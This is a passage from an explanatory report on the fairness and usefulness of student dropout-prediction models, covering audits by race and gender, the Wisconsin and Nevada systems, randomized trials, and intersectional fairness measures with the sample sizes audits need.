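The evidence supports testing each model rather than following a general rule about using race. A college can train a model with and without race and compare how Black and white students with the same score fared. In Virginia, this test would have supported using race in the course model but not in the degree model. The objections to using race are stronger if a flag can harm students, for example by steering them out of a major. The law may also restrict whether a college can use race.

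Colleges need to record students' race to check a model for racial bias, even if the model doesn't use race as an input. They can run these checks even when a vendor keeps the model secret. Bird and colleagues point out that most of their tests needed only the predicted scores and the students' outcomes, broken down by race.

### Where the audits agree and disagree

The table shows which students each audit found more likely to be flagged needlessly and which more likely to be missed. For the European university, it shows whose average scores were too high or too low compared with their counterparts'.

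| Audit | More often flagged needlessly | More often missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gándara and colleagues, United States | Black and Hispanic students | White and Asian students |
| Bird and colleagues, Virginia | Black students | White students |
| Karimi-Haghighi and colleagues, Europe | Foreign students, students with low admission grades | Women, nationals, students with high admission grades |
| McConvey and colleagues, Ontario | Domestic students, men, under-25s | International students, women, over-25s |

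Gándara and colleagues reviewed several earlier studies and found that in most, models wrongly flagged successful students from racial minorities more often, whatever data the models used.

With both the European and the Ontario model, needless flags were more common in the group with the higher dropout rate. In Europe, foreign students dropped out more often than nationals, and the model gave them too many high scores. In Ontario, they dropped out less often than domestic students, and the model missed them. A college therefore can't tell from a group's label which error to expect, and has to look at its own dropout rates.

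The audits disagree about whether models overestimate or underestimate Black students' risk. Gándara and colleagues concluded from error rates that their models were biased towards predicting failure for Black students. Bird and colleagues found similar error rates but concluded the opposite, because they also compared students the models had scored equally.

Gándara and colleagues did not make this comparison, so nobody knows whether their models also ranked Black students too low. Researchers did make it for Virginia's community colleges and Wisconsin's middle schools, and found that the models ranked white students ahead of Black or non-white students who were at equal or greater risk.

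## What does being flagged bring a student?

When a model ranks a student's risk too low, the harm depends on what support the student would have received if flagged, and how much it would have helped. Researchers have tried to measure the effect of being flagged by comparing students just above and just below a cut-off, and by randomly choosing which schools or students get extra support.

### Either side of Wisconsin's cut-off

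Flagged students are at higher risk to begin with, so comparing all of them with all unflagged students can't show whether flags help. Perdomo and colleagues avoided this problem with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff that determines how they are treated.

Wisconsin gave students a red, high-risk label if their score plus the margin of error was below 78.5, and a yellow, moderate-risk label if it was just above. Students just either side of that line are almost identical, but the state advised schools to act on red labels immediately and to look at yellow ones only afterwards. If students just below the line graduate more often than those just above it, the red label is the likely reason.

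The researchers used students within one point of the line, from districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. They fitted this equation:

Y = α + τR + βR(u − t) + γ(u − t)

Y is 1 if the student graduated on time and 0 otherwise, u is the score plus the margin, and t is the cut-off. R is 1 for a red label and 0 for a yellow one. The terms with β and γ let graduation rates rise or fall with the score, at a different slope on each side of the cut-off. τ is the jump in the graduation rate at the cut-off. The researchers did the same for the cut-off between green and yellow.

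| Change of label | Students compared | Effect on graduating on time | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow to red | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Green to yellow | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |

The first estimate is about five more graduates for every 100 students who got a red label instead of a yellow one. That would be a large effect, roughly the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the data are compatible with anything from two fewer graduates to nearly twelve more, including no effect. The study makes a very large benefit or a large harm unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the system helps moderately or not at all.

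The main problem is that the study had too few students. Those on either side of the line had similar attendance, race and family income, and the scores did not bunch on one side, so the comparison looks sound. But the researchers would have needed about four times as many students to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 4.8 points. When they widened the range to two points either side of the line, the estimate fell to 2.4 points, with an interval from −2.5 to 7.3. They also report a 75 percent interval for the original estimate, from 0.8 to about 8.8. It excludes zero, but this is weak support because such intervals miss the true value one time in four.

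The results for separate groups are even less certain. A red label instead of a yellow one raised on-time graduation by an estimated 1.8 points (−7.0 to 10.7) among non-white students and 2.8 points (−5.0 to 10.6) among students from low-income families. The estimate for girls was almost zero. The estimate for all students is higher than the one for non-white students, so the estimate for white students must be higher still, at about 9 points if the groups are weighted by size. Perdomo and colleagues see no reason to believe that the effects differed, and the gap may well be due to chance because the intervals are so wide. But the results don't rule out a larger benefit for white students.

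The comparison also provides little evidence about students far from the line. A student with a score of 40 might gain much more from a red label than one with a score of 75, or might gain nothing. And because it compares red students with yellow ones, it would understate the value of help if schools also helped many yellow students.

In a separate test, the researchers trained one model to predict graduation from students' records and another that could also use the state's labels and scores. If the labels had changed who graduated, the second model might have predicted better. Its AUC was 0.863, compared with 0.862 for the first. This test could easily miss an effect, because the state calculated its scores from much the same records.

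A summary of The Markup's investigation, printed alongside the essay by Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students from Wisconsin, stated that the state's algorithms "don't work". The final version of the Berkeley paper, from September 2023, supports a weaker conclusion, that the system may have raised graduation rates but the evidence is too imprecise to be sure.

### What happened in randomised trials

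The largest school trial tested a whole early warning system rather than a single label. Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, randomly assigned 73 high schools in three Midwestern states. Thirty-seven adopted the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System, a seven-step routine for finding and supporting students at risk, in 2014–15, while the other 36 carried on as before. The schools had 37,671 first- and second-year students.

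| After one year | Schools with the system | Other schools | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10 percent of school time | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | No |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% | No |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | No |

In a school with 1,000 students in these two years, the system would lead to about 40 fewer being chronically absent and 50 fewer failing a course. Perdomo and colleagues mention only the drop in absence when they summarise the trial, which makes it sound less successful than it was.

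However, the share of students who were behind on credits did not change. A student can fail one course and still have enough credits, so some of those who avoided a failure may never have been in danger of graduating late. Attendance and course grades predict graduation, but Faria and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether improving them makes students more likely to graduate.

It is also unclear why the system worked where it did. Few schools carried out the seven steps fully. Schools with the system were more likely than other schools to have a team responsible for students at risk, but they did not review data more often or offer more kinds of help. Perhaps the same help reached students who needed it more, or staff paid more attention to absences. If attention was the reason, a more accurate model might have added little.

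*An efficacy study of a ninth-grade early warning indicator intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar trial with ninth-graders in 41 schools over two years. According to Perdomo and colleagues, it reached similar conclusions.

Trials at universities have been less encouraging. *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (Plak, Cornelisz and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised experiment that gave student counsellors at a Dutch university risk predictions for first-year students. The system was good at identifying students at risk, but counselling that used it did not reduce dropout or increase the credits students earned. Students in the comparison group could still see a counsellor, so the trial shows only that the predictions added little to existing counselling.

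A much larger American trial, Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), tested the support itself. It offered intensive advising, backed by data on students' progress, to a randomly chosen half of about 10,000 students at eleven universities. On average, the extra advising had no detectable effect on students' progress, but students did benefit at Georgia State University, which led the project and had years of experience with this kind of advising. So a college that buys similar software can't assume it will get Georgia State's results.

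MAAPS chose students because they came from low-income families or were the first in their family to attend college, not because a model had flagged them. Its results are therefore better evidence about whether advising works than about whether a risk score identifies the right students to advise.

Average effects also don't show which students benefit. If a school has two groups of equal size, a 4-point fall in chronic absence could be a 4-point fall in both groups, or an 8-point fall in one and no change in the other. The second result would widen an existing gap if the group that benefited already had less chronic absence.

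### What the label itself can do

A label can discourage a student who learns of it, and it can lower teachers' expectations even if the student never does.

Townsend and Newton were in their third year of high school when a reporter told them about Wisconsin's system. Newton wrote that the words "high risk" do not motivate students to graduate, especially those already struggling. Townsend thought the state should use its predictions to improve schools in high-risk areas, such as the schools she had attended on the north side of Milwaukee, instead of making individual students feel inferior.

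The two had not known about the labels, so the predictions could have affected them earlier only through adults. Townsend's essay shows how this might happen, though her example does not involve the system. Her grades had fluctuated, and her counsellor would not recommend her for Advanced Placement courses. Newton and her parents encouraged her to apply anyway, and she was enjoying two of the courses when she wrote. A red label could give a counsellor another reason not to recommend a student for such courses.

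Experiments show that what teachers are told about pupils can affect those pupils' IQ scores. In *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make rapid progress, when in fact the names had been picked at random. Over the year, the named pupils' IQ scores rose more than their classmates' in the first two grades, but not clearly in the older ones. Raudenbush (1984) pooled 18 such experiments and found that the effect was largest when teachers had known their pupils for two weeks or less, and close to zero when they had known them longer.

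This is relevant to Wisconsin, where, according to Perdomo and colleagues, high school counsellors mainly used the scores to sort incoming ninth graders whom the staff had not yet met. A false alarm could do more damage at that point than in the middle of the year, when a teacher has other evidence. But these experiments raised teachers' expectations of some pupils and did not lower them for others, which would have been hard to justify ethically. They therefore provide only indirect evidence about a label like "high risk".

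The Wisconsin comparison is more direct, because it measures the combined effect of any help and any stigma. Among all students near the line, it suggests that a red label instead of a yellow one did not lower graduation by much more than 2 points. For non-white students, the interval extends to −7 points, so considerable net harm remains possible. Graduation is also a narrow measure, because it misses the loss to a student who graduates on time after a counsellor has steered them away from harder courses.

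### Nevada, where a flag brings money

Nevada uses a dropout score to decide how much money its schools get. Low-income districts there had nearly 35 percent less to spend per student than wealthier ones, the largest gap of any state, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Nevada asked AI which students need help. The answer caused an outcry*. The state hoped the score would help close that gap.

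Infinite Campus, the company whose software Nevada's schools use for student records, calculates the score from about 70 facts about each student, including grades, attendance, behaviour and home circumstances. Education Week (2024) reports that the score runs from 50 to 150, with lower scores for students less likely to graduate, and can change daily. Districts in several other states use it to choose individual students for attention. Nevada uses the score from around 1 October in budgeting for the following school year.

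*Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state's school funding commission, explains the formula. In the 2025 budget year, schools got a base amount of $9,414 per student, plus 35 percent of that, about $3,294, for each student who counted as at risk. Students count as at risk only if their scores are in the lowest fifth statewide. If a flagged student also has a disability or is learning English, the school gets money for that instead of the at-risk amount.

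Before the change, Nevada counted students as at risk if they qualified for free or reduced-price lunch. The table shows what happened afterward, using figures from the Nevada Department of Education. Its last row is the total divided by the number of students.

| | 2022–23 (lunch eligibility) | 2023–24 (score) | 2024–25 (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who brought at-risk money | 271,618 | 63,049 | 60,727 |
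| Total at-risk money | $66.9 million | $197.8 million | $200.1 million |
| Money per student | $246 | $3,138 | $3,294 |

The number of students fell by more than 200,000, or 77 percent. Part of the fall comes from the rule against double counting. In 2023–24 the score put 97,395 students in the at-risk group, but about a third of them already brought in money because they had a disability or were learning English.

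The total budget almost tripled at the same time, so most districts got more at-risk money even though far fewer of their students counted as at-risk. The losses fell mostly on districts where the score flagged hardly anyone.

| District or charter school | Students, 2022–23 | Students, 2024–25 | Money, 2022–23 | Money, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark County (Las Vegas) | 214,782 | 52,804 | $51.8 million | $174.0 million |
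| Washoe County (Reno) | 17,991 | 3,147 | $4.3 million | $10.4 million |
| Elko County | 2,332 | 281 | $1.6 million | $0.9 million |
| Democracy Prep | 971 | 496 | $234,000 | $1,634,000 |
| Mater Academy of Nevada | 1,951 | 60 | $470,000 | $198,000 |
| Doral Academy | 1,293 | 5 | $312,000 | $16,000 |

Mater Academy's campus in East Las Vegas serves many children in poverty, and its principal was among those who protested. Nearly 2,000 of Mater's students qualified for the money under the old rule, and 60 did two years later. Many of the others are presumably poor but attend regularly and pass their courses. A program to prevent dropping out has little reason to fund students who will probably graduate, but leaving them out is a mistake if the money is meant to make up for poverty.

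A limit in state law contributed to the fall, along with the algorithm. According to the Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*, the law defines at-risk students as the 20% who most need help to graduate. The law lets the State Board of Education consider poverty, the risk of dropping out and low test results. With the 20% limit, any measure, including poverty alone, would have excluded most of the students who had counted before.

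The score puts 46 percent of Nevada's Black students in the at-risk group, compared with 23 percent of Hispanic, 9 percent of white and 4 percent of Asian students. Whether these shares match each group's actual risk is unknown. A flag in Nevada brings a school over $3,000, so schools gain money from false alarms and lose it when the score misses an at-risk student. Tanner and colleagues found that flagged students did much worse on tests, with 60 percent at the lowest level in English, compared with 26 percent of other students. But they assumed, without testing it, that the score predicts graduation accurately.

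Poor records could also distort the payments. The Nevada Independent reported that some principals did not know which facts the score uses and so may not be entering the right data. A school could then lose money because of missing data rather than because its students need less help.

The group of students who count as at-risk also changes quickly. Between the first two annual counts that used the score, 16,984 students (27 percent of the group) lost their at-risk status because their scores no longer qualified. Another 19,055 joined the group because their scores now did. If Nevada had used direct certification, which counts students whose families receive certain public benefits, only 12 percent would have lost their status through a change in eligibility. Large districts can absorb some of this turnover, and Clark County's count barely changed. But Washoe County's count fell by 36 percent,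 and its at-risk funding fell from $15.4 million to $10.4 million in one year.

*Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage*, published in May 2026 by the advocacy group Educate Nevada Now, argues that the formula punishes success, because students helped by the money will score better and then no longer bring in funding. The group reports that Clark County has since lost $36 million in at-risk funding. It wants the state to use direct certification, which it expects would cover 90,000 to 100,000 students.

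The incentive is real, but the turnover doesn't prove that successful students are losing support. Scores also change by chance, and a student can leave the lowest fifth because other students' scores have fallen. Educate Nevada Now cites the nearly 17,000 students who lost their status but not the larger number who gained it. A broader definition would make budgets steadier, but unless the state adds money, each flagged student would bring in less.

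Nevada has been reviewing the rule since the protests. In October 2025 a subcommittee of the State Board was working on a new definition of "at-risk", according to the Nevada Department of Education's *"At-Risk" Subcommittee Meeting* (2025). The Commission on School Funding (2025) also has a mandate to recommend changes to how the state identifies the students most in need.

The Nevada Department of Education's *Commission on School Funding Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that in April 2026 the commission's working group on the subject was still waiting for data on what the at-risk money had achieved. The commission supported providing more than one kind of extra money for the same student but had not decided how much to pay for overlapping needs. In May the Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) listed the one-fifth rule as one of four possible topics for the single bill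 the commission may propose to the legislature.

In Nevada, being flagged doesn't guarantee a student anything. The money for a flagged student goes to the district or charter school, and the student may never notice it.

### High risk and high benefit are different things

Ranking students by risk makes sense if those at highest risk gain the most from help. Perdomo and colleagues note that every early warning system that relies on predicted risk makes an assumption of this kind: how suitable a student is for help depends on how likely they are to graduate without it. But what a program can achieve for a student is a different quantity:

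benefit = P(graduates with help) − P(graduates without help)

Suppose Ben has a 90 percent risk of dropping out because he has to support his family, and advising can't change that. Ana has a 40 percent risk, and advising would raise her chance of graduating from 60 to 75 percent. A perfectly accurate model ranks Ben first. But a college with 100 places in its advising program would gain about 15 graduates by giving them all to students like Ana, and none by giving them all to students like Ben.

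The difference also matters for fairness. If most students in one group are like Ben, a college that ranks by risk will give that group most of the advising places. An audit will find that few of the group's at-risk students were missed, but the group will gain little from the advising. Ranking by benefit would produce more graduates but leave out the group in greater need. It would be better to offer Ben a different kind of help, such as a grant, but the college won't learn this from either ranking if advising is the only help it considers.

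Real programs can show a milder version of the problem. Nevada gives extra support to its lowest-rated schools, which 39 percent of the state's at-risk students attend. Tanner and colleagues estimate that this support improved results in maths and English, particularly in Clark County, but somewhat less for at-risk students than for their schoolmates. This is a reason to doubt that the students at highest risk benefit most, but not a reason to withdraw the support, since at-risk students still gained from it.

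A college could try to predict how much each student would benefit from help, but this is much harder than predicting dropout risk because nobody can observe the same student both with and without help. To estimate benefit, researchers need to run a trial that assigns help at random and then find out which kinds of students gained more from it.

In *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education* (2020), Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues tested short exercises over two and a half years with about a quarter of a million students in 247 online courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. Some exercises asked students to plan when and how they would study, and others asked them to write about how the course related to their values. The planning exercises made students more active in the first few weeks but did not raise completion rates. The values exercises raised completion among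 students from less developed countries, but only in courses where those students had been falling behind.

The researchers then used machine learning to choose the best exercise for each student, but this did no better than giving everyone the same one. Targeting may still be useful elsewhere. The exercises were short and cost almost nothing to give to everyone, whereas a college with 100 advising places has to choose who gets them. In the New York experiment with financial aid reminders, researchers found a worthwhile way to choose half of the students. But if a quarter of a million students were too few to learn which exercise suits whom, a single college is unlikely to learn from its own records which students will gain most from advising.

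A trial needs about four times as many students to detect a 5-point difference in the benefit of being flagged between two equal-sized racial groups as to detect a 5-point benefit overall. It needs even more if one group is smaller than the other.

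## Why can a model that is fair by race and fair by gender still fail some students?

Most of the audits so far compared students by one trait at a time, such as race or gender. A model can miss equal shares of Black and white dropouts, and equal shares of boys and girls, and still miss most of the Black girls who drop out. Researchers have proposed several definitions of fairness that cover such combined groups, but these definitions are often hard to apply because many schools have too few students in each group to measure errors reliably.

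### How an average can hide a group

Legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in her 1989 paper *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to the observation that racism and sexism together harm Black women more than the sum of their separate harms. Suppose an employer hires Black men for its factory and white women for its office, but no Black women at all. Counting its hires by race and by gender separately would not reveal this, because it hires both Black people and women. Later writers extended the idea to class, disability, nationality and sexual orientation.

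The same thing can happen with predictions. Suppose 100 students in each of four groups eventually drop out. The table shows how many of them a model misses.

| Missed dropouts | Boys | Girls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| White | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Both | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

The model misses 40 percent of the future dropouts of each race and each gender, but it is three times as likely to miss a Black girl who will drop out as a Black boy who will.

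This example is unusually symmetrical. More often, one group is probably much smaller than the other, so the combined error rate mostly reflects the larger group. If 180 Black boys and 20 Black girls drop out, and the model misses 63 of the boys (35 percent) and 17 of the girls (85 percent), its false negative rate for Black students is still 40 percent.

One cause is a formula that adds up the effects of separate traits. Suppose a district has equal numbers of students in the four groups, and 10 percent of white boys, white girls and Black boys drop out, but 30 percent of Black girls do. A formula with one weight for race and one for gender can't represent this. The best it can do, by the usual least-squares method, is this:

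| | Actual dropout rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| White boys | 10% | 5% |
| White girls | 10% | 15% |
| Black boys | 10% | 15% |
| Black girls | 30% | 25% |

The average score is exactly right for Black students, white students, boys and girls, but wrong for all four combinations of race and gender. Leaving race and gender out of the model could make the errors worse. If the students' other records looked alike, the model would give everyone a score of 15 percent, half the actual dropout rate for Black girls.

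### Subgroup fairness

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a system that gives a positive label to every Black man and every white woman but to nobody else. It labels half of each race and half of each gender. They call this "fairness gerrymandering", whether or not anyone intended it, and propose a stricter test, subgroup fairness, that covers a large number of groups at once. For missed students, the test requires the following of every group:

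share × gap ≤ γ

Here "share" is the proportion of all students who both belong to the group and drop out, "gap" is the difference between the group's false negative rate and the overall rate, and γ is a limit that the auditor chooses.

If the 400 dropouts in the first table come from a district of 2,000 students, Black girls who drop out make up 5 percent of students. Their false negative rate is 20 points above average, so the product is 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.01. If a smaller group has 20 dropouts, they make up 1 percent of students. If the model misses all 20, the group's false negative rate is 60 points above average, and the product is 0.01 × 0.60, or 0.006. By this measure, the model is less unfair to the smaller group, even though it misses a larger share of that group's dropouts.

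Foulds and colleagues object that this weighting neglects minorities, whom an intersectional definition should protect most. Kearns and colleagues include the weighting because nobody can estimate error rates accurately for tiny groups. Their reason is sound, but with the weighting, a model can pass the test even if it fails a small group completely. A district that uses the test should therefore also check the unweighted gaps.

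Finding the worst-treated group can be difficult too. Ten yes-or-no traits divide students into 1,024 possible groups, and Kearns and colleagues proved that no fast method is likely to find the worst group in every possible dataset. But ordinary machine learning often works in practice. With only students' protected traits, outcomes and flags, an auditor can train a second model on the students who dropped out to predict, from their traits alone, which of them the early warning system missed. If the second model predicts this well, the traits it relies on describe a group that the system treats differently.

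The auditor has to limit the search to groups that simple rules can describe. Kearns and colleagues point out that every imperfect model is completely wrong about a group of students, namely those it got wrong. An unlimited search would always find that group.

### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) starts from calibration instead of error rates. Its condition, multicalibration, requires scores to be accurate within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. If a model meets this condition, about 30 percent of the Black girls with scores of about 30 percent drop out, and the same is true for girls, Black students and every other group on the list.

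They also give a method for achieving this, which alternates between auditing and correcting:

1. Start with any set of scores, even 50 percent for everyone.
2. Take one group on the list and find its members with similar scores. Compare their average score with the share of them who dropped out.
3. If the two differ by more than a chosen tolerance, add the difference to the score of each of these students, or subtract it if the scores are too high.
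4. Continue through the list, and then start again, because correcting one group can upset another that overlaps with it.
5. Stop when every group passes.

The scores in the second table show why the loop has to repeat. For simplicity, suppose the auditor's list contains only Black students and Black girls, and the auditor compares only each group's overall average, with a tolerance of 2 points. Black students' average score is 20 percent, which is correct. Black girls' average is 25 percent but should be 30, so the auditor adds 5 points to each Black girl's score. This raises the average for all Black students to 22.5 percent, so the auditor subtracts 2.5 points from every Black student's score. That lowers the girls' average to 27.5 percent, so the auditor adds 2.5 points to each girl's score to bring it back to 30. Black students' average is then 21.25 percent, which is within 2 points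 of the correct value, so the loop stops.

Black boys, who weren't on the list, end up with a score of 12.5 percent instead of 10. The full method would detect this, because it also compares students with similar scores, and the Black students with scores near 12.5 percent are all boys. But if all the Black girls had a score of 30 percent, while half had a 10 percent risk and half had a 50 percent risk, the method would detect the error only if the list included a group that separated the two halves.

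The loop always ends, because each correction brings the scores closer to students' actual risks. For the same reason, the final scores are at least about as accurate overall as the original scores, so a school that uses multicalibration doesn't have to give up accuracy for fairness.

The method needs a lot of data. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' formula, halving the tolerance multiplies the number of records needed by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8. These figures describe the worst case, so real data may require fewer records. An auditor who repeatedly checks and corrects scores on the same few students also risks fitting the scores to chance patterns, and part of the method is designed to prevent this.

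Like ordinary calibration, multicalibration usually leaves error rates unequal when groups' dropout rates differ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues don't consider unequal error rates discriminatory in themselves. They also state that their method can't correct unfair data. If a school's records wrongly count transfers as dropouts, multicalibrated scores will reproduce that error for every group.

### Differential fairness

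Foulds and colleagues propose a third definition, differential fairness, which compares every combined group with every other:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(result | group i) / P(result | group j) ≤ e^ε

The "result" can be a flag or no flag. If every group has the same chance of each, ε is zero, and ε grows as the chances differ more. The definition extends the 80 percent rule, a guideline in American employment law under which a group's chance of a favourable outcome shouldn't fall below 80 percent of another group's. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of about 0.22.

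In this form, the definition requires similar flag rates even for groups with different dropout rates. Foulds and colleagues defend this by arguing that differences in risk often result from unfair treatment, which a fair system shouldn't reproduce. That argument suits college admissions better than dropout prevention. If flagged students get tutoring, equalizing flag rates takes tutoring away from the groups at greatest risk, whatever caused that risk.

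Comparing errors is more useful here. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes work by Morina and colleagues that extends the definition to error rates. In the first table, the false negative rate is 60 percent for Black girls and 20 percent for Black boys. The ratio is 3, so ε is 1.10, but ε is zero when an auditor compares only races or only genders. Foulds and colleagues proved that a limit on ε for all combined groups also holds for each trait separately, but the table shows that a limit can hold for each trait without holding for the combined groups.

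Differential fairness gives a small group as much weight as a large one, so it avoids the weakness that Foulds and colleagues see in subgroup fairness. But this means a few students can determine the result. If a group has three dropouts and the model flags all of them, the group's false negative rate is zero, and the ratio of another group's nonzero rate to it is infinite. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) estimates such rates with statistical models instead of raw counts.

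### Who chooses the groups?

All three definitions protect only the groups that somebody decides to check. Foulds and colleagues check every combination of traits on a list of protected traits. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues would include any large enough group that a simple calculation can identify from the records, even one unrelated to race or gender. Neither approach can protect students in foster care if the district doesn't record which students are in it.

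Mathematics doesn't determine which traits to include when checking a model for fairness, and including too many makes the groups small. Five racial categories, two genders, two income levels and disability status make 40 groups. Adding whether a student is learning English makes 80. If 400 students in a district drop out, the average is five dropouts per group.

A district could start with the groups that students, families and staff are worried about, then use an automated search to look for others. McConvey and colleagues suggest giving student advisory boards authority over fairness criteria. A board would then have to decide which groups matter most before anyone sees the results, which would make it harder to choose groups that make the model look good.

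### Intersectional audits of student-success models

The largest audit of this kind covers four public American universities. In *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023) used data representing more than 200,000 enrolled students a year to predict whether first-year students would return the following autumn. They divided students into four groups by sex and by whether they belonged to an underrepresented minority. For each group they calculated the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks students by risk, then subtracted the lowest from the highest.

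They report differences in performance between the combined groups that did not appear when they compared one trait at a time. They also tested whether a university could use models from the other three instead of training its own. The average of the three borrowed models predicted about as well as a local model at every university and did not widen the gaps between groups. This could help a small college with few records of its own, although the college would still need local data to check how well the borrowed models worked for each group.

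The AUC gap is a limited measure of who gets help because it can be zero even when a model underestimates the risk of everyone in one group, as Model 2 did in the invented school with 150 places.

Other studies suggest that the results of an intersectional audit depend heavily on how researchers set it up. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) uses data on students who had dropped out, graduated or were still enrolled. Many fairness measures allow only two categories, so researchers often merge some. On one measure of unequal errors in predicting dropout, the gap between international students and others was 0.22 when the calculation first merged the data into two classes, and 0.42 when it kept all the classes. For groups that combined several traits, merging could instead overstate a gap, as in one comparison where it overstated the gap in accuracy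 by 0.16.

*Intersectional Divergence* (2025) examined predictions by race and sex in three datasets, including one on law students, and concluded that checking a single trait was not enough to understand a model's biases. Some other work in education covers different predictions, such as *Beyond Predictive Accuracy*, which audits models of test anxiety by sex, migrant status and race.

A small difference in AUC between groups can't show that a model works equally well for everyone when some groups have very few students. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, discuss a 2024 study by Zambrano and colleagues of models that estimate what students have learned. Zambrano and colleagues found that the largest AUC difference between intersectional groups was 0.033, and they concluded that the models were not particularly biased against anyone. The data included 831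 white students but only 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students and 4 Native American students.

### How many dropouts does an audit need?

A false negative rate is a share of the students who drop out, so its reliability depends on the number of dropouts in a group, not the number of students. The usual margin of error is:

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the rate and n is the number of dropouts. If a model misses 12 of 30 dropouts, its false negative rate is 40 percent. The margin of error is about 17.5 percentage points, so the model's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 58 percent.

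Comparing two groups takes many more students. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, an auditor needs roughly this many dropouts in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To reliably detect a difference between rates of 40 and 50 percent, an auditor needs 385 dropouts in each group. If 20 percent of students drop out, each group must have 1,925 students. Adding students to only the larger group has a limited benefit. With 30 dropouts in the smaller group, an auditor can reliably detect only gaps of at least about 25 points, even if the other group has thousands.

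A large university may not have enough dropouts either. One of the four universities that Gardner and colleagues studied had about 1,000 training records, and 57 percent of its students returned for a second year. Another had about 30,000 records, but 98 percent of its students returned. If minority men made up the share of each student body that the totals suggest, and left at the average rate, each university had about 38 dropouts in that group.

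Choi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated data. They made 10 percent of predictions wrong in each of two groups, one with 10 members and the other with 990, so the model was equally accurate for both. Over 100 repetitions, the middle 90 percent of the differences between the groups' false positive rates ranged from −11.5 to +18.8 percentage points. Because 30 percent of each group was in the positive class, only seven members of the smaller group could become false positives, and each mistake among them changed the group's rate by 14 points. An auditor who tested such a model once could mistakenly conclude that it was biased against one group or the other.

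Choi and colleagues warn that a college might then "correct" a bias that doesn't exist and harm minority students. They recommend reporting a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, instead of only a single number or a verdict of "biased" or "not biased". Researchers can calculate the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the test records, allowing repeats within each sample, and seeing how much the result varies. But bootstrapping can't add information. If a model caught all six dropouts in a group, every new sample will also show a false negative rate of zero, and the interval will be far too narrow.

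A small group can sometimes provide real evidence. For example, the test data included 42 Ontario students whose gender was listed as unknown in the college's data. McConvey and colleagues published only rates for these students, but just one set of counts fits those rates. The table adds 95 percent intervals.

| | Gender unknown | 95 percent interval | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 33% (6 of 18) | 16% to 56% | 7% | 3% |
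| False negative rate | 29% (7 of 24) | 15% to 49% | 41% | 56% |

Even the lower end of the interval for the false positive rate is more than twice the rate for men. The model very probably flagged successful students in this group more often than other successful students, but it could have been twice or eight times as often. The false negative rate is too uncertain to show whether the model missed a smaller share of the dropouts in this group than of the men who dropped out.

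### Checking many groups at once

The more groups an auditor compares, the more gaps will appear by chance. If a model treats 20 groups identically and the auditor tests each one at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent, assuming the tests are independent. A common remedy is to divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, but a stricter threshold requires more data. With 20 comparisons, detecting a difference between rates of 40 and 50 percent would take about 730 dropouts per group instead of 385.

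Measures based on the best- and worst-treated groups, such as the AUC gap and differential fairness, have the same problem. If ten groups each have 30 dropouts and the model's real false negative rate is 40 percent in all of them, the highest and lowest measured rates will still differ by about 27 points on average. An auditor can guard against this by using one year's students to find suspicious gaps and the next year's to confirm them.

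Another approach is to let groups borrow information from each other. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses regression to do this, and it notes a connection with the James-Stein estimator, a classic method of improving several uncertain estimates by pulling them towards one another. A simple version is:

estimate = w × (the group's own rate) + (1 − w) × (the rate expected from similar groups), where w = n / (n + k)

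The constant k is small if groups really differ a lot and large if they don't. Suppose k is 30, a model misses 60 percent of the Black girls who drop out, and the rates for Black students and for girls suggest a miss rate of 40 percent. The estimated miss rate for Black girls is then 45 percent if 10 of them dropped out and about 55 percent if 100 did.

Pooling makes most estimates more accurate, but it can hide the differences an intersectional audit is meant to find. It is based on the assumption that a small group probably resembles the groups it overlaps with, so a very different group will look more ordinary than it is. Auditors who publish pooled estimates should therefore publish the raw counts beside them.

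### ABROCA

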